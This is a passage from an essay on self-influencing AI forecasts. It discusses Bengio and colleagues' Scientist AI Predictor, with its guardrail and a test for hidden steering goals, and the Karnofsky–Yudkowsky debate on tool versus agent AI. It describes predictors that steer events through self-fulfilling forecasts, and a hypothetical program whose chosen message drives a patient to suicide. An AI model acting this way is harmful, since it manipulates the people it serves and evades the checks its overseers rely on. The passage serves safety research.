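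The model's inferences depend on what other information it has. Given that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it may infer that he went home to his family. Given also that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer an earthquake instead. The model therefore applies the inference reading to a prompt that merely describes an action.

They found that training gives a model no incentive for or against the output reading. The model's predictions never influenced the training data, so allowing for such influence would not have made them more accurate. But the data also contain no cases where a prediction should have influenced events and didn't, so ignoring influence would not have made them more accurate either. The text does include people reasoning about how others will react to their forecasts, and a model could learn to reason that way about its own.

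One remedy they considered resembles random erasure, but the prompt only describes the erasure, stating that people had promised to ignore the model's output if a random device told them to, and that the device did. The model treats this description as evidence too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrigged device orders erasure 1 percent of the time, and the model assigns a 0.1 percent probability to someone having rigged the device to always order it. After reading the prompt, the model should raise the probability of rigging to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9 percent. If an unrigged device orders erasure only once in 10,000 times, the probability rises to 91 percent, and the forecast mostly describes a world with a rigged device.

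Hubinger and colleagues also considered asking only about the past, which a prediction can't change. But a model can use its own existence as evidence about the past, and its answers may resemble those of other AI systems in the world it describes. They came to think that prompts would probably have to describe worlds with no powerful AI. That excludes most questions about what will happen if people keep using such systems.

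### Stop-gradient training

A model that keeps learning after people start reading its forecasts gets data about its own influence. What it learns from that data depends on how its training calculates corrections. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson worked this out in another post from 2023.

When the event's chance is q = f(p), changing the forecast p changes the expected squared-error loss in two ways:

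slope of the loss = 2(p − q) + f′(p) × (1 − 2p)

The first term comes from how well the forecast fits the event, and the second from the forecast's effect on the event. Training lowers the loss by moving p against the slope. A stop-gradient removes the second term by treating q as fixed when calculating the slope.

For the theatre at p = 0.60, the first term is zero, so training with a stop-gradient leaves the forecast there. The second term is 0.4 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.08. With both terms, training would raise the forecast to 0.80, where the terms are 0.24 and −0.24, which cancel.

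Ordinary training on outcomes has a built-in stop-gradient. After each campaign, the program records a success or a failure and calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored against that same result. This calculation leaves out any effect the different forecast would have had on the result. If each correction is a quarter of the slope, the theatre's forecast moves on average from 0.80 to 0.74, 0.698, 0.669 and onwards towards 0.60.

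Treutlein and Hudson proved that such training converges to a self-consistent prediction under these conditions:

- The forecast starts close enough to that prediction.
- The reaction function is smooth there, with a slope below 1.
- The scoring rule is strictly proper, and the best expected score curves upwards there.
- The corrections are small enough.

In the bank example, the slope of the reaction function is 0.4 at the prediction 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Training can therefore settle at 0.1 or 0.9, but it drifts away from 0.6. For the traffic-jam forecast, the slope is −1, so small corrections converge but repeated full corrections do not. If each correction closes a fifth of the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability of a jam, the forecast moves from 0.3 to 0.38, then to 0.428, and continues towards 0.5.

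So a stop-gradient leads to the third procedure in the table. The forecasts are honest, and nothing in the training favours one self-consistent prediction over another for its effects, but people still react to the forecasts.

Other training methods bring the second term back. Reinforcement learning tries out different outputs and strengthens those that receive more reward. If the reward is the forecast's score, it will favour 0.80 over 0.60 for the theatre, because 0.80 scores better. Selection among finished models can have the same effect. Suppose a developer deploys two models and keeps the one with the lower loss. A model that announces 0.80 has a loss of 0.232, against 0.240 for one that announces 0.60, so the developer keeps the first even if both were trained with a stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that a model may pursue a different aim on new questions even if its training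 set the right incentives.

Dividing the influence among many forecasters has an effect similar to that of a stop-gradient. If a market publishes the average of its traders' forecasts, each trader has only a small effect on the event. In the theatre example, two equal traders who take each other's forecasts as given would both announce 0.65, while a hundred would each announce about 0.601.

### Experiments on language models

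The ambiguity that Gui and Toubia found in questions about prices can affect any prompt. *A Tale of Two Structures* (2025) gives an example in which 75 percent of conversations are about the weather, but only 50 percent of conversations that open with "It is a sunny day" are. A model should put the chance of a conversation about the weather at 50 percent if it treats this opening as an observation, and at 75 percent if it treats it as an intervention.

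Writers disagree about how much a model can learn about interventions from text. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that language models trained on passive text learn P(Y | X), and that a model with a separate input for actions is better suited to predicting what those actions cause. Karnofsky's prediction function has such an input, but the paper concedes that a model with one can still learn spurious correlations from purely observational data. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific writing contains many statements about interventions, so a model can learn about them by reading. Both points can be true, since a model may know the result of a drug trial and still treat an ordinary sentence about a patient taking the drug as a clue to how ill the patient is.

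Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested the distinction in small networks of about 26 million parameters, trained from scratch on artificial worlds. In each of 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder made X and Y tend to move in opposite directions, although raising X from outside would raise Y. The network saw four records from the world and had to predict Y after an intervention on X. Every training question was about an intervention too, so the three versions below differed only in the records that came with each question:

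| Records | Right direction | No clear direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experiments | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is not very surprising, because observations alone can't reveal a hidden confounder. The second row is more informative, because those networks had experimental results and still got the direction wrong in 19 worlds. Doubling the number of experiments didn't fix this, but removing the observations did, and the networks then got 7 of 9 worlds right. The four errors in the last row are about as many as even a perfect method would make by chance with records this noisy.

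Networks with 0.93 billion parameters showed the same pattern. They got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds with mixed records and in 3 of 50 with only experiments.

X raised Y in every training world, so part of the success in the last row came from a habit of predicting that Y would rise. On textbook problems where X lowers Y, the network trained only on experiments still predicted a rise in 24 of 27 cases. Xun then retrained the networks on worlds where X could raise or lower Y. The version trained only on experiments learned to infer the direction from them in worlds like those it had trained on, but the version trained on mixed records learned almost nothing from its experiments.

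If large language models behave similarly, wording a question as an intervention may not be enough to have it answered as one. Someone who asks about flushing the pipes and pastes in the town's old logs may get an answer that leans towards the inference reading. But these networks were tiny and had never seen ordinary language, so the experiment shows how the mistake can arise without showing how often today's chatbots make it.

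Current models can partly answer implementation questions. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested how well five leading models could predict the effect of various ideas on the scores for eight small machine-learning tasks. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in the results, while those from GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 explained very little. All five models underestimated large changes. The models had written the ideas themselves, but they were no more optimistic about their own than about other models' ideas, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations.

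To allow for the effect of its own forecasts, a model would also need some idea of what it will forecast. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tested whether models can predict the cruxes of forecasts, the considerations that most affect them. In one set of twelve comparisons, the predictions fell short of their baselines by 8 to 28 percentage points. When GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3 32B each predicted both their own cruxes and the other's, each was at most marginally better at predicting its own.

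In both studies, forecasts could not change the events they predicted, so the studies don't show which of the four procedures a language model would follow if people acted on its answers.

### Writing the reading into the question

Training doesn't settle which reading the system learns, so a developer could try to specify it in the question. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) suggests asking for the outcome given how people react to the forecast. In a simplified epidemic, infections spread only if people take no precautions. A single public forecast that infections will spread can turn out wrong because it makes people careful. A pair of forecasts, one for each reaction, stays correct whichever way people react. There is only one correct answer as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through people's reaction.

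A confounder can violate that condition. If the water system reports "flush", the officials always flush, and 90 percent of flushes turn out well. If it reports "no flush", they flush only contaminated pipes, and 70 percent of those flushes turn out well. The chance of a good outcome given a flush depends on the report, even though the report affects the water only through what the officials do. Asking about do(officials flush) avoids this problem because the answer is 0.90 whatever the report.

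### The Scientist AI Predictor

The Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues described in July 2026, is the fullest recent attempt to specify which reading a system learns. It estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements and a fixed dataset. Most of the dataset takes the form "this person claimed X", so that the Predictor learns to explain why people make claims instead of repeating those claims. Ordinary computer code around the Predictor, which they call the scaffold, controls what gets published.

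They distinguish the Predictor's estimate, Q, from the number the scaffold publishes, which is called the report here. The Predictor has to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(report = q)),

meaning the probability of y, given x, if the scaffold publishes q. Adding do(report = q) may change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past.

Suppose the newspaper's AI publishes a 90 percent chance of a bank run. Someone who conditions on that report would infer that the AI had found something wrong with the bank's loans. If we treat the report as an intervention, the quality of the loans stays the same, and only what depositors do next can change. Ortega and colleagues proposed treating a model's own actions as interventions so that the model doesn't take them as evidence.

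The requirement covers the system's reports, but not what people do. If a hospital asks for the chance of a good outcome given that the officials flush, the Predictor should condition on their choice and answer 0.78. An official who wants the implementation answer also has to ask about an intervention on the flush. The design determines how the system reads questions about its own output, but users have to word the other two kinds of question correctly.

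The Predictor receives no training signal from the effects of its reports. Its dataset stays fixed during training, and later observations of a report's effects can only go into the dataset for a future Predictor. The rules also forbid choosing among versions of the Predictor by how well their published forecasts turned out, the kind of selection that favoured 0.80 for the theatre.

### Why the target is unique

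Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. Let P₀ be the prior, meaning the probabilities before any data, and D the dataset. The target is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D),

which is a single number whenever P₀ gives x and D together a positive probability.

For the theatre, the Predictor learns a separate answer for each possible report, such as 0.56 if the scaffold publishes 0.50. None of these answers depends on which report the scaffold chooses. The target is the reaction function f, as the dataset and prior describe it. This function can have a unique value at every point even if f(p) = p has three solutions or none.

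Even when training has a unique target, that target can be wrong about the world. Without records of the urge to smoke, the data in the smoking-gene story fit both a world where making people smoke gives a 0.50 chance of cancer and one where it gives 0.80. If the two worlds are equally likely under the prior, Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.65. This is the only correct target for training, but it is wrong in both worlds. The same problem arises with reactions to a new system's reports, because the first dataset can contain few examples of them. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the data.

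### Who chooses the report

The fixed-point problem returns when the scaffold has to publish something. Bengio and colleagues want it to find a number that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(report = q)).

In the theatre example, the scaffold would publish 0.60. In the school example, no number satisfies the equation, so the scaffold could publish the one that comes closest, 0.50, and the true chance after publication would be 0.30. In the bank example, the values 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all satisfy the equation, so the scaffold has to choose one.

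The scaffold must choose a report by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of some harm. In the bank example, it would publish 0.1, deliberately steering depositors away from a run. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the goal is written in code that people can read, not hidden in the Predictor. Heitzig's rule could serve as the criterion instead.

The scaffold also includes a guardrail, which withholds a report if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too much compared with publishing nothing. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the harm is a bank run, and its chance is 0.59 if the newspaper publishes nothing. Publishing a forecast of 0.9 raises the log-odds from 0.36 to 2.20, while publishing 0.6 raises them only to 0.41. A guardrail with a limit of 0.5 on the increase would block the first report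 but not the second.

Both the choice and the guardrail rely on the Predictor's estimates. People can audit the rule "publish the least harmful consistent report", but if the Predictor underestimates the harm from one report, even a scaffold that applies the rule correctly will publish it. The rest of the safety argument is about why training is unlikely to produce a Predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm.

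### A test for hidden goals

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the kind of steering they want to exclude with a marker that moves one step left or right each round. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast of that chance, provided the forecast is between ¼ and ¾, so every forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor could bring the marker to position 10 by announcing ¾ whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and ¼ whenever it is to the right, and checking its forecasts would reveal no errors.

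They define a property that rules this out, called consequence-invariance. If swapping some future events for others leaves the prior unchanged, it must also leave the Predictor's answers unchanged. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged here, so the forecast of a step right from position 5 must equal the forecast of a step left from position −5. A Predictor that steers towards 10 gives a ¾ chance of a step right from 5 but only a ¼ chance of a step left from −5, so it isn't consequence-invariant.

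A Predictor that steers towards 0 satisfies the property, because 0 is its own mirror image. The property therefore rules out some hidden goals and permits others, depending on which symmetries the prior has. A real bank has no obvious symmetry that swaps runs with calm.

### Proofs, assumptions and missing tests

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian target is consequence-invariant. They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm above a set level even with the guardrail in place:

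chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at the random starting points of training, and C is the most that training can multiply the share in a band. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in 10,000.

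The proof takes only a few lines. The harder part is showing that C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues support only with informal arguments. For R, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

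They say that the theorem doesn't assume independence but the figure depends entirely on it. A Predictor that wrongly treats a certain kind of flattery as harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages for that one reason. If one Predictor in 100 makes this mistake, R is at least 0.01. An appendix acknowledges that dangerous Predictors stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

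The argument for C is that training contains no signal about the consequences of reports, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is more persuasive, because the training lacks the reward that reinforcement learning would supply. But Bengio and colleagues have not shown that removing every explicit signal makes training consequence-invariant. They suggest using a stop-gradient to keep losses on future events from changing the Predictor's beliefs about the past, but leave open whether that would be enough.

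Other assumptions are that some correct causal model is among those the Predictor can represent, that the laws governing future events also governed past ones, and that the Predictor comes close to the Bayesian answer on the questions people ask. Even the perfect Bayesian answer might not be safe enough, because many reports that each pass the guardrail could together cause harm. The theorem also covers only one Predictor at a time, so it doesn't apply to a case like the thousand phones, where many systems respond to one another.

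The formal language in which the paper defines its questions doesn't include expressions like do(report = q). Bengio and colleagues sketch how to add them and leave the details for later. The paper also lists requirements for sorting text into claims and facts but doesn't give a finished algorithm, and it reports no experiments with a trained Predictor.

They do propose some tests, such as training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not establish it, because the search might have missed them.

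## Does building a tool instead of an agent remove the problem?

The Scientist AI design separates the part that estimates from the part that decides what to publish. Karnofsky had proposed a simpler separation, in which the program estimates and a person decides what to do. If the simpler separation is enough, many of the difficulties described so far apply only to programs that choose their own outputs.

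### The case for a tool

In Karnofsky's program, the action being considered is an input. The five-and-ten agent had to suppose that its own calculation gave a particular result, and it took the smaller bill. A tool asked about flushing the pipes only has to suppose that officials open some valves. They could do that whatever the program prints, so the program can work out the consequences without a model of itself.

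Karnofsky thought, though not with high confidence, that intelligence involves considering possible actions and scoring each one, and that these two steps are separable. If programmers can separate these steps from execution, they can leave out the instructions to execute anything. One of his examples was Watson, IBM's system for playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which could display its candidate answers and their scores without speaking any of the answers.

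The user can also vary the question. For the water system, the implementation answers favour flushing, by 0.90 to 0.86, but the officials can ask again under each supposition about the pipes. If the pipes are contaminated, the answers are 0.70 for flushing and 0.30 for not flushing. If they are clean, the answers are 0.95 and 1.00. Officials who can detect contamination can therefore flush only the contaminated pipes. This gives 0.94, the best result on the output reading, and the program never has to predict how anyone would respond to it.

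Some commenters on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* were sympathetic. One thought the main point was that a tool is safer because people get more feedback, seeing each result before anything happens. Another imagined a decision procedure with no goals of its own. It takes a list of options with a value for each and returns the best option's position in the list, which people can then use or ignore.

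In narrow tasks, the readings give nearly the same answer. When one driver asks for a route, the car hardly affects the traffic, the driver usually follows the directions, and the app has most of the information that would influence the driver's choice. Most of the software Karnofsky listed does jobs like this, which may be why the ambiguity had caused so little trouble. The readings differ slightly for chess programs, which he also listed. A program's score for a sacrifice assumes strong moves afterwards, but a weak player who makes the sacrifice and then plays on alone may lose.

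### Choosing what to show

The 2012 commenter who distinguished the readings thought that building a tool would leave these problems in the prediction function. Yudkowsky found another problem in the program's last line, `report($leading_action)`. Karnofsky had said that only the prediction function needed abilities that people and computers lacked, but in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky listed four parts that nobody had explained how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding good plans without trying them all, and explaining the result.

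Explaining a good plan is hard because the reasons for it may be too long or difficult for anyone to check. A chess computer's reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of continuations. A program might recommend a DNA sequence for a cancer drug when no biologist can confirm that the resulting protein will fold as predicted.

The program therefore has to select what to say. In Yudkowsky's more formal description, it models the user and the universe, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match the universe after each possible explanation, and chooses an explanation on that basis. This uses the output reading, because the program compares the predicted results of displaying different texts.

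Karnofsky replied in the comments with a design meant to avoid such choices. It used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which weighs every computer program that could have produced its observations and picks the outputs with the highest expected reward. Karnofsky's program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects. It would print and answer using fixed procedures that were not designed to influence the reader. People would examine the policy and adjust the program until the policy no longer looked destructive. They would then carry out the policy by means other than the program.

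Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future sensory data. Its models need not contain anything a person would recognise as a house or a patient, so a fixed procedure would have nothing readable to print. Listing a plan's effects is also difficult. Suppose two plans would both rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program that lists every effect would never finish, and one that lists only the important effects would need information about what people care about.

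Karnofsky replied that software developers regularly overcome such obstacles. Google Maps doesn't find routes the way its users would, but its display lets them understand what it recommends. Programmers of a map know in advance what users need to see, so the example is weaker evidence about a program that must explain plans in any field.

Another commenter asked whether a tool version of AIXI would treat its own printed text as an action. AIXI's models of the world take its output as an input and predict what it will observe next. If the printed text is that output, AIXI chooses the text for its effects; otherwise, the models lack a required input. Karnofsky's design has the same problem. It computes the best policy for a machine whose outputs act on the world directly, but people are supposed to carry that policy out. An agent's ranking of its own outputs may not match the ranking of human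 actions, so deleting the "execute" instruction from an agent is not enough by itself to produce a tool that answers the implementation question. The designer also has to give the prediction function a separate input for what people do.

### The patient who is told that death is certain

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a simplified version of an example from a reader called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease most cheaply. The program replies that the patient won't get rid of it and will unavoidably die soon, and that the report is 99.999 percent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone and the cure cost nothing, so the program has met its goal.

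To select this reply, the program has to predict how the patient will react to each possible reply and then pick the one whose predicted result scores best. The prediction uses the output reading, and it is correct. A designer could use the same prediction to block the message. The harm comes from choosing messages by their effects, using a scoring rule that leaves out the patient's survival.

Karnofsky's loop goes through actions for the patient to take, so this message would not be among its options. With the same careless scoring rule, it might still rank suicide first. But it would have to display that recommendation, and a patient who wanted to live would reject it and correct the question. In Yudkowsky's example, the plan is to show the patient the message, so the patient sees the message but never the plan.

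The reply also doesn't fit its goal well, since it says the patient will not get rid of the disease and then earns credit for getting rid of it. Yudkowsky used the example to warn about scoring a program on the accuracy of what it tells people, which doesn't require mentioning the cost of the cure. Telling the patient that death is certain could make it almost certain, and so easy to predict, just as announcing a bank run could make the run almost certain.

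Yudkowsky pointed out that scoring the program on how well things turn out has a different fault. The program may print something false because the patient would get a better result by believing it. Either way, a program that only prints text can do harm if it selects the text for its effects. The example doesn't show whether a tool has to select text this way, and it doesn't depend on any ambiguity in the patient's question.

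### The program, step by step

Karnofsky's loop begins by calling the prediction function on an action. The program avoids logical counterfactuals here because it need not suppose anything false about its own calculation, but it doesn't avoid the inference reading. A function fitted to the town's old records gives flushing a 0.78 chance of a good outcome, whether a tool or an agent calls it. The fixed data set makes this harder to correct because the program can't run an experiment. Karnofsky did allow a tool to report what further data it needed and why, so people could run the experiment.

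The output reading can also return at this step if other people use the same tool. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that many drivers follow directions from Google Maps and Waze, which changes the traffic the apps are forecasting. When 1,000 drivers use the route program, one may ask how long the bridge will take. This is an implementation question about a single car, but the program has to predict its own output to answer it, because the bridge will take 10 minutes or 40 depending on the directions it gives the other 999 drivers.

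Leaving out any concept of "self" doesn't prevent this. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) discusses a predictor that doesn't identify with any object in its model of the world. That model may still contain a machine that makes accurate predictions, and that machine is in fact the predictor.

Next, the program ranks the actions by score. This requires no new supposition, but it favours actions whose scores are too high. Suppose 100 plans each have a 50 percent chance of success, and the forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest forecast will be about 75 percent on average, although the plan that receives it is no better than the rest.

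*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an extreme case, the siren world, which is an imagined future that appeals to people who inspect it but is bad in ways they don't notice. The essay's first example is an evil AI that designs such a future deliberately, but it argues that an unconstrained search could also find one without any intent to deceive. Settling for a good enough option avoids much of this risk, but Karnofsky's loop always keeps the highest-scoring one.

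At the report step, a program with a fixed display, such as a line on a map, doesn't use the output reading. It does use that reading if it chooses its wording, or which effects to mention, by predicting how the reader will respond. Readers also respond to fixed displays, so the designers still need to know what effects the output has to judge whether the tool helps. They can find out by experiment, for example by comparing towns randomly chosen to receive the tool with towns that don't receive it.

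With a tool, the user decides what to do. If the officials using it have information the tool lacks, their choice is evidence about the pipes. A prediction that uses this evidence doesn't help the officials while they are choosing, but a hospital that consults the same tool after their decision needs one.

Finally, the first forecast has to allow for the possibility that the user will ask again later. Suppose a driver can take a main road in 25 minutes, or a back road that takes 20 minutes if its level crossing is open and 50 if it is closed, which happens 30 percent of the time. If the driver switches off the app after setting out, the back road takes 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 minutes on average. If the app stays on, it can suggest a detour when the crossing closes, which cuts those trips to 30 minutes. The back road then averages 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23 minutes and is the better choice.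 To rank the roads correctly, the program needs a model of itself so that it can predict its own later advice. This causes no paradox, because the later run uses new data and the earlier run can simulate it.

### Lists, recommendations and obedience

A tool that lists options without ranking them comes closest to removing the problem. For the water system, it could print the chance of a good outcome with and without flushing, both for contaminated pipes and for clean ones. The officials would then decide whether to flush. Someone still has to choose which options and effects to list, though a fixed rule can do this in a small task. The numbers must also come from experiments or properly adjusted records, or the list will contain answers to the inference question. If a bank regulator published the chance of a bank run under each possible policy, the forecasts would also have to account for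 how depositors would react to reading them.

A tool that recommends one action needs more care, because if it recommends "flush" every time and the officials obey, the town does worse than it did without the tool. The tool could predict how officials will respond to each recommendation, or its designer could add conditional actions to the candidates. "Flush only if you detect contamination" scores 0.94 on the implementation reading, which beats both of the simple actions. It also scores 0.94 on the output reading if the officials follow it. This works only if the designer knows that the officials can detect contamination. A recommending tool can therefore avoid predicting its own influence when its candidate actions let users act on what they know.

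If the user always obeys, the implementation and output readings match, provided the report has no other effects and no other copies matter. But the user's judgment then contributes nothing. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't made much progress in specifying what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. We can calculate part of that gain in the water example. Officials who veto "flush" whenever they find the pipes clean raise the chance of a good outcome from 0.90 to 0.94. Officials who approve everything lose that gain, along with any chance of stopping a plan that is harmful in some other way. When users always obey, the tool is an agent that acts through them, and calling it a tool doesn't make it safer.

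When the officials obey the program, their choices no longer depend on what they privately know, so that knowledge can't confound the new records. But if the program recommends the same action every time, nobody learns what the other action would have done.

### Tools that become agents

People can also remove the human step. Tallinn pointed out in 2011 that a short main loop would turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent. In their published emails, Karnofsky answered that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

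Gwern argues that it is tempting to remove the person who reviews a tool AI's decisions, for two reasons. The first is economic. If a person's review takes up half the time of each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the speed, so the gain from removing the person grows as the AI improves. The second is that the person may stop contributing anything useful. When people and chess programs played as teams, the people at first improved the results, but from around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games.

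Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better. A system that chooses its own experiments, training examples and calculations can learn more from the same effort than one that takes its data as given. An agent can also do whatever a tool can, by taking no action except answering, though Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

By late 2026 much of this had happened. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was running a paid driverless taxi service in several US cities, and AI companies were offering personal agents that send email and make purchases for their users.

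Some AI systems are still used as tools. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, for example, consult AI models but issue the official forecasts themselves. This case is consistent with Gwern's argument, because he allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the shift from tools to agents. Driverless taxis and shopping agents count against Karnofsky's expectation that people would take the last step themselves.

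Turning a tool into an agent can make the question about its actions clearer. The agent carries out its own choice, so its output and the action taken no longer differ. It can also try actions at random and learn their effects directly, which a tool with fixed data cannot do. These changes remove two sources of disagreement among the readings, but the agent also acts without a person who might have stopped a bad plan.

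### Ambiguity and danger

Participants in the 2012 debate often treated the ambiguity of the question and the danger of the system as one problem. Karnofsky's argument that a program with no driving goal has no reason to trick its user is compatible with the commenter's argument that "if someone took this action" has several meanings.

Tallinn's master program, which queries the tool for ways to strip the atmosphere of oxygen, is dangerous even though its question is unambiguous. A more accurate answer makes the result worse. Specifying how to interpret the question would not help, but limiting who can use the system and what they can connect to it might.

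The water system can go wrong in the opposite way. If its forecasts came straight from the old records, officials who trusted them would leave contaminated water in the pipes, even if the system were a tool with no goals, no internet connection and a fixed display.
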